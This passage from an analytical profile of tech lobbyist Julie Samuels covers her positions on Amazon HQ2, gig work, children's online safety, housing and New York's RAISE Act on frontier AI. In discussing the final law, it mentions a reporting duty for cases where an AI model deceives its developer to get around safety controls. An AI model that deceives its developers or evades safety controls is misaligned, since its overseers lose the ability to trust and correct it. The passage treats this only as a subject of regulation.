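Some critics also thought officials had exaggerated the benefit. Young, Moran and Braun (2019), in *The Inside Story of Amazon HQ2*, noted that the city already had 4.6 million jobs and had added 71,000 in 2018. Amazon's first 25,000 jobs would have added roughly 2,500 a year over about ten years. The comparison makes the project look less vital to the city as a whole, but it does not refute Samuels's argument about clusters, which depended more on the kind of jobs than on their number.

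Amazon withdrew on 14 February 2019. It blamed state and local politicians who would not work with it, and cited a poll it had paid for in which most New Yorkers supported the project. According to WHYY's *Amazon drops plans for New York headquarters* (2019), the leader of the State Senate had recently nominated a strong critic of the deal to a board with control over it. Governor Andrew Cuomo blamed the Senate, and de Blasio blamed Amazon. George Arzt, a political consultant, told Young and colleagues that nobody had run a proper campaign for the project. He thought Amazon could have won the neighbourhood over by offering $100 million for the subway at the start.

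In Tech:NYC's *February 2019 Newsletter*, Samuels worried about the message sent to the next company or generation of founders, and asked members to sign a petition presenting New York as a welcoming place for technology. She did not break with the deal's opponents; the same newsletter reported that Tech:NYC had just hosted Johnson for a discussion of transit.

That December, Amazon announced more office space at Hudson Yards in Manhattan, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2019). The fear that technology companies would stay away proved overstated, at least for Amazon.

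Samuels told City & State in 2021 that she still thought the city would have been better off with the headquarters. But she called the defeat "a useful wake-up call" that had taught people in technology to deal with policymakers and others affected by their plans. This lesson addresses Johnson's complaint about the process, and Arzt would have agreed with it. It does less to address objections to the subsidy or Amazon's treatment of unions, since more meetings would not have changed either.

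### Gig work

On 16 October 2019, Samuels testified to a State Senate committee about people who find work through apps and other online platforms. American employers must pay their employees a minimum wage and contribute to unemployment insurance, among other things, but they generally owe none of this to independent contractors. The platforms mostly treated their drivers and couriers as contractors.

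Samuels opposed both main proposals for change. California had just passed AB5, a law meant to reclassify many contractors as employees. In her written testimony in *Public Hearing, Examination of the Gig Economy*, Samuels (2019) argued that workers could lose the freedom to choose their hours and that companies might have to redesign services people relied on. Senator Diane Savino, who chaired the hearing, had instead proposed a separate legal category in a bill, the Dependent Worker Act. Samuels thought its definition was so loose that it might cover any company that handled payments. She also objected that the bill would not give every independent worker health care or unemployment insurance.

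She accepted that "the status quo is not working" and proposed portable benefits, which belong to the worker and continue from one job to the next. Her examples included Social Security and New York's Black Car Fund, which covers drivers. Suppose a courier works fifteen hours a week for each of two app companies. She may not count as a full-time employee at either, but under a portable system both companies could pay into a single account for her health insurance.

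In her testimony, Samuels mentioned insurance exchanges, benefit pools and the state's own resources, but she did not say whether platforms would have to contribute, or how much. That was the central question for Uber, a Tech:NYC supporter, because AB5 could make it pay the costs of employing its drivers. She also described the workforce very broadly, saying that 34 per cent of New York City's workers were freelancing. That figure includes designers and film editors as well as drivers. Her case for independence is much stronger for designers and editors, many of whom set their own prices and choose their own clients, than for Uber drivers, who can't really do either.

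### Leaving and coming back

In July 2021, Samuels announced that she would step down, citing the coming change of mayor and her hope that New York could turn from pandemic emergencies to recovery. Jason Myles Clark succeeded her in January 2022. He had spent nine years as an assistant attorney general for the state, and Tech:NYC presented him as a community leader who would widen access to technology jobs.

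During Clark's year, cryptocurrency prices crashed, tech companies that had gone public in 2021 lost much of their value, and new stock market listings almost stopped. Besides working at Hangar, Samuels joined the "New" New York Panel, a group of about 60 people that advised the city and state on economic recovery. In its December 2022 report, the panel suggested using technology to improve bus routes and making libraries better for remote work. It also suggested matching funds for small companies' research, an idea that, according to Eisenpress, seemed to have led to a $6 million item in Governor Kathy Hochul's next budget proposal.

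Clark left in February 2023 for a job he did not name. Samuels took over again, first as president and executive director and later as president and chief executive.

### Children, social media and phones

In June 2024 New York enacted the SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts the personalised feeds that social media companies can show to minors without a parent's consent. In a statement published by Tech:NYC (2024), Samuels said that legislators had good intentions but had left important questions open: how companies would check a user's age, which websites the law covered, and whether it would ban algorithms that filter out harmful material. The attorney general would have to settle these points in regulations, and Samuels had little faith in that process.

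Platforms use the same sort of software to rank posts by what will keep a teenager watching and to filter posts about self-harm out of sight. A law that simply banned ranking for minors would stop both.

The following year she publicly supported Hochul's all-day ban on phones in schools. Samuels told Newcomer that people had called her in surprise, and that she couldn't understand why. In her view, someone can want the technology industry to do well and also think children should not be on their phones in class.

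Her positions are consistent, since she never opposed the aim of the SAFE for Kids Act. But the two measures placed very different demands on the companies she represents. The SAFE for Kids Act regulated how companies such as Meta and Snap, both of which have people on her board, run their products. The phone ban left enforcement to schools. It may have reduced the time teenagers spent on the platforms, but the companies did not have to change anything, so her support for it is weak evidence of how far she would go against a large member's interests.

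### Housing and Mayor Mamdani

Samuels also served on a city charter revision commission, a temporary body that proposes changes to New York's basic law to voters. At a public meeting on 7 January 2025, she said that a growing economy was "impossible" if people could not afford to live in the city, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Julie Samuels on housing affordability's link to economic vibrancy*. She told Newcomer that Tech:NYC had also always been "on the YIMBY train", referring to the "yes in my backyard" movement for more building.

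That November, voters approved the commission's proposals to make housing easier to build. In a statement the next day (Tech:NYC, 2025), Samuels welcomed the result as good for the technology industry and the city, without mentioning her part in it.

Zohran Mamdani won the mayoral race in the same election. Mamdani, a democratic socialist, had won the Democratic primary in June on promises that included a rent freeze for some apartments and a trial of city-run grocery stores. Some investors reacted furiously online. Samuels told Schwartz that she was "still unpacking it" and was confident that New York would thrive under any mayor. After the general election, she promised to work with Mamdani.

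By March 2026 she had a clearer plan, to look for issues on which the mayor and the industry already agreed. She conceded that Mamdani would not have been the industry's first choice, but said that more people at Google had donated to his primary campaign than at any other employer. She argued that a company that has to recruit those people can't treat the mayor simply as an enemy.

She mainly suggested improving the technology in city government. Mamdani had ordered every agency to appoint a chief savings officer, who would have 45 days to find savings, and Samuels thought AI could help. She called the idea "doge with empathy", after the Trump administration's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency, and said it would not involve firing people. She also wanted to update computer science teaching in public schools, building on a ten-year programme that Wilson had helped start under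 de Blasio. The programme was a useful precedent because de Blasio, like Mamdani, had come to office as a critic of the city's wealthy.

Samuels expected disagreements over charter schools, which technology executives tend to support, and over any cuts to programmes for gifted pupils. Taxes could cause a more serious conflict. She doubted that a tax proposal alone ever drives people out, but she thought California's proposed tax on billionaires had shown that threats to leave were sometimes real. In New York she saw no active proposal to fight, and Hochul, whose agreement the mayor would need, had consistently refused to raise income taxes.

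## New York's AI safety law and her views on AI

When Newcomer asked Samuels in March 2026 for Tech:NYC's top three issues, she said it was "all AI". Her biggest fight over AI had been about the RAISE Act, which New York's Legislature passed in June 2025. Its sponsors, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, wanted to reduce the risk of rare disasters caused by frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models and the most expensive to train.

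### What the Legislature passed

The bill applied to very few companies. As passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It imposed duties only on companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", defined as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through an AI model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime for a human.

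A company that met the threshold had to:

- write a safety protocol, publish it with any necessary redactions and review it every year;
- keep records of its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning about it;
- hold back any model whose release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which let whoever has them run the model. The company had to report a theft if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been harmed yet. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for each later one.

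The bill's wording could still change after it passed in June. A New York governor can take until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can also ask for changes, called chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the governor negotiates these with the sponsor and legislative leaders. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill and the Legislature passes the changes the following year. The talks are private, and the process gave lobbyists six months to try to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul and her staff.

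### The startup argument

Samuels publicly opposed the bill within days. In an 18 June statement (Tech:NYC, 2025), she said that several new bills, "including the RAISE Act", were well-intentioned but would squander New York's position as a leader in AI. She said they would impose heavy burdens on businesses, "especially startups and smaller companies", and keep industries such as finance and medicine from adopting the latest AI. According to the National Law Review, Tech:NYC strongly urged Hochul to veto the RAISE Act.

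The thresholds don't support the claim about startups. A ten-person company that builds a scheduling tool on a model from OpenAI has not trained a frontier model, so it would have had no duties under the bill, and neither would a hospital or bank that buys the tool. A startup that spent $20 million training its own model would also have fallen outside the bill. The bill set a lower limit of $5 million for models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, but a company that made one had no duties until its total spending passed $100 million.

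A few unusually rich startups would have qualified. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, which was thought to be training models on a large scale without any revenue. Otherwise, the direct costs would have fallen on companies such as Google and Meta, both Tech:NYC members. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one. In the patent debate, Samuels had argued that legal costs crush startups, and she could name small companies that had paid them, but her June statement on the AI bills named no small companies. The statement also covered several bills, so some of her complaints may have applied more to the others.

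Other opponents made a stronger argument about the bill's indirect effects. CCIA (2025), a trade group for computer and communications companies, warned that the bill would especially harm publicly shared models, which startups build on. A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall them or stop someone from removing the safeguards. If it feared punishment for what strangers did with the model, it might stop publishing, and startups would lose a free tool. The AI Alliance, which spoke for open-source developers, made a similar argument and added that computing power was a poor measure of danger because smaller models were already competing with the largest.

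This could have happened, but the text limited the risk. Harm done by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and reasonable precautions could have prevented the harm. CCIA also said the bill would remove legal protections that developers use to manage their liability. The version that passed had no such provision and expressly let developers argue that someone else was responsible.

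The sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, replied in August that large companies had already accepted similar rules, noting that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had volunteered to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI (Gounardes, 2025, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible*). This was good evidence that big developers could bear the cost of compliance, but weaker evidence about whether they would keep sharing their models.

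Engine, which Samuels once ran, signed a joint letter against the bill in May 2025. The letter, published in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, used Tech:NYC's figures for the number of AI startups in New York, but Tech:NYC did not sign it. Among the letter's main objections were compulsory annual audits and fines tied to a company's computing costs and headcount, both of which the Legislature removed before passing the bill. Samuels's biography lists board seats at Engine and Chamber of Progress, which also signed, but gives no dates, so she may not have held either seat at the time. Even if she did, she would not necessarily have approved the letter.

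### Copying California

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, a frontier AI law that required safety disclosures from large developers but did not bar them from releasing a dangerous model. On 9 December Hochul sent the sponsors a marked-up copy of their bill. Issie Lapowsky, who broke the story in Transformer, reported that Hochul had crossed out the entire text and replaced it with California's, almost word for word.

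Samuels publicly defended the idea the following week. President Trump had just signed an executive order meant to stop states from regulating AI, and Congress had passed no law of its own. In WSHU's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill*, she said that California's law was workable and that New York should copy it. "There would be a de facto national standard," she said, because every major technology company operated in both states.

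Matching laws would save companies some legal work. But a stricter New York law could have set a national standard, since a developer that reported incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline would also meet California's 15-day one. Samuels's argument was a reason for the two states to agree, but it didn't show that California had chosen the right level of strictness. Bores called SB 53 a "good first step that states should build upon". Lapowsky added that the largest developers already had to obey SB 53, so a copy would do little except let New York's attorney general punish them too.

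Samuels may not have wanted all of Hochul's changes. Lapowsky's anonymous sources said Tech:NYC had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's during the negotiations, and that Hochul's rewrite went further than the organisation had sought. Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources were right, Samuels dropped those preferences or kept them private once the governor made her offer.

### Fundraising and lobbying

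Both sides raised money for Hochul while the bill awaited her decision. The San Francisco Public Press, citing *The New York Times*, reported that Bores co-hosted an event at a Manhattan restaurant on 3 October that brought in nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election campaign. It cited a second *Times* report that Hochul had travelled to San Francisco to raise money with the help of Samuels and Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill. The Public Press gave no date or total for the San Francisco trip.

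David Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, wrote that Conway and Tech:NYC "have held recent fundraisers for Hochul". He named no source and may have meant the same trip. He cited the *Times* only for a Tech:NYC representative's remark that the group wanted the bill to look more like California's. It is also unclear whether Samuels helped as a private citizen or on behalf of her members.

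Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on the governor's decisions. The timing looks bad, but the bill's supporters had paid for access as well, and only their total is known. Hochul had other reasons to choose California's text, including Trump's order and requests from many AI companies. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that AI companies and startups had been urging her to follow SB 53 more closely.

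Other groups ran the most aggressive campaign. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it acts independently of candidates. It had more than $100 million, and its main funders included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It ran advertisements against Bores, who was a candidate for Congress. Conway's backing links it to the San Francisco fundraiser, but none of these reports connects Samuels or Tech:NYC with its money or advertisements. Transformer found that a separate group funded by Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. Gounardes said he had seen nothing so intense since the fight over his social media bill, the SAFE for Kids Act.

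### What the final law kept and lost

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after the sponsors had won back a few points. In a statement published by Tech:NYC (2025) the same day, Samuels called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". She thanked the governor and did not mention startups. The agreed changes, set out in the New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, replaced the entire June text.

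| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Trained a frontier model and had revenue above $500 million the previous year |
| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Must describe in detail how the company handles the risk; the company must follow it |
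| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, but for a narrower set of incidents |
| Stolen model weights | Reportable if the theft shows an increased risk | Reportable if the theft leads to death or injury |
| Release of a dangerous model | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | No general bar |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

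The ban on dangerous releases was the most serious loss. A company can still be fined for breaking its own safety plan, so a promise in the plan not to release a dangerous model has some legal force. But the company writes that promise and may weaken it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The fines are also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company large enough to face one.

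The new reporting rule is also weaker, though slightly less so than critics said. Lapowsky wrote that under Hochul's first proposal, companies would have to report only after harm had occurred. That is true of most incidents in the final law, including the theft of model weights. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. The company must report this even if nobody has been hurt, as long as the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

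Legislators did get some provisions that California lacks. The law kept the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a company has good reason to believe an incident has happened. The new office, funded by large developers, can write further rules. In City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, Gounardes said New York now had "the strongest law in the country". He may be right, but California was the only serious competitor, and New York's law is much weaker than the bill he passed in June.

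The changes did little for ordinary startups, which were already exempt. They helped companies that spend heavily on training but earn less than $500 million. Under the final law, these companies still have some duties, including filing a basic report on each new frontier model and giving 72-hour notice of incidents, but the attorney general's fines apply only to larger companies. The final law also covers more small firms because it dropped the $100 million cost test from the definition of a frontier model. A startup that found a cheaper way to use the same amount of computing power would now have to file those reports.

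The amendments passed the second chamber on 11 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which cites the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Hochul signed them on 27 March, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Until then, companies have to comply only with California's version.

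In her interview with Newcomer that March, Samuels said Tech:NYC had "worked really hard" with Hochul on the law at the end of 2025. She gave the governor most of the credit, saying Hochul had seen that New York could have its own version as long as it worked with California's. Samuels said the state would not let companies "run amok" but would not create barriers for no reason either.

She has said very little in public about the disasters the law is supposed to prevent. Her June 2025 statement endorsed regulation that "prioritizes safety, transparency, and accountability", and in March she agreed when Newcomer said that AI needed to be built ethically but that caution should not stop people from embracing it. She did not discuss in either place how likely an AI-assisted biological attack might be, or what a company should do if its own tests found a serious danger. Her arguments concerned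 the cost and consistency of regulation, so it is hard to tell whether she thinks the risks are real but the June bill addressed them badly, or that they are too remote to legislate on yet.

### Building it in New York

She had much more to say about the economy. She argued that "technology is coming" and that regulation can shift its course only slightly, so New York could either work out how to build it well or watch other places do so. She mentioned competition with Texas and China.

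This argument works better for data centre restrictions than for the RAISE Act. A company refused permission for a data centre in New York can build it in Texas. But the RAISE Act applies to frontier models used in New York wherever their developers trained them, so a developer that moved would still be covered unless it also gave up its New York customers.

Samuels expected engineers in California to build the underlying AI technology and New York's companies to work out who would use it and pay for it. She did not expect New York to lead in basic AI research, though Empire AI, a project she admired, could change that a little. Empire AI is a consortium of public and private universities, including Columbia, Cornell and the state and city systems, that is building a supercomputer in Buffalo with state and private money. She said the first version was already running and the machine would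 eventually cost about $700 million.

Only academics in New York can use Empire AI's computer, and Samuels expected this to attract researchers who could not get comparable computing power at other universities. She compared its likely effect on the state to Stanford's on Silicon Valley. Newcomer was partly sceptical, because private AI companies in San Francisco spend so much more. Samuels replied that academics also want a machine that no company controls. The comparison with Stanford is still a hope, since the computer could help produce research without leading to companies like those that grew up around Stanford. The final RAISE Act exempts Empire AI entirely.

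Samuels said history showed that disruptive technologies always create more new jobs in the end, but added that she didn't want to be "too Pollyanna-ish" and that the transition would be messy. That week, the payments company Block announced it would lay off about 40 per cent of its staff and attributed the cuts to AI. Even if she is right about the long run, people who lose their jobs may not get the new ones, and she offered no specific plan to support them.

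Her main practical example was Decoded Futures, a free programme run by Tech:NYC's foundation. It pairs nonprofits with volunteers from technology companies, who spend eight weeks teaching them to use AI and build simple tools. Samuels said the aim was to help organisations with few resources do more, for instance by automating spreadsheets, without laying anyone off. She saw a serious risk that a few people would profit from AI while everyone else was left behind.

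The programme takes about 20 to 25 nonprofits at a time and was on its fourth group in March, so it had reached 100 at most. Samuels estimates that New York has hundreds of thousands of nonprofits. The programme may well be useful to the people who attend, but it is far too small to affect how the state shares the gains from AI. It also serves Tech:NYC's interests, because Samuels hoped that people who had tried AI would be less afraid of it.

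### The data centre pause

Samuels told Newcomer that debating bans on data centres was "a real distraction" from preparing workers for AI. She preferred Hochul's plan to let companies build if they paid for their own power. That June the Legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres that use at least 20 megawatts, and Samuels urged Hochul to veto it. She said a blanket moratorium would slow investment that the economy increasingly depended on, according to a news story that Awesome Capital reposted as *NY set to pass one year pause on data* (2026).

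Hochul disappointed Samuels on 14 July by ordering her own pause of up to a year on permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide pause in the country. In WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026), Samuels called twelve months "far too long" and said it would encourage companies to invest elsewhere. She also promised to keep working with the governor. As in the fight over Amazon, some construction unions sided with her because they expected to lose work.

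Her objection is strongest for projects that could easily go to another state. But many supporters of the pause wanted to protect local electricity bills and water supplies, and a data centre built in Texas instead would not threaten either in New York. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the moratorium bill, said that power requests for proposed data centres totalled more than 9,000 megawatts, according to The New York Times' *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026). The pause exempted projects that already had all their permits. Samuels did not say how long a pause she would accept.

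In September, Hochul announced further rules on transparency, safety and incident reporting for data centres (Hallum, 2026, *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*). She had not yet decided on the Legislature's broader moratorium in October, when Gonzalez (2026) argued for it in *New York still needs more AI regulation*.
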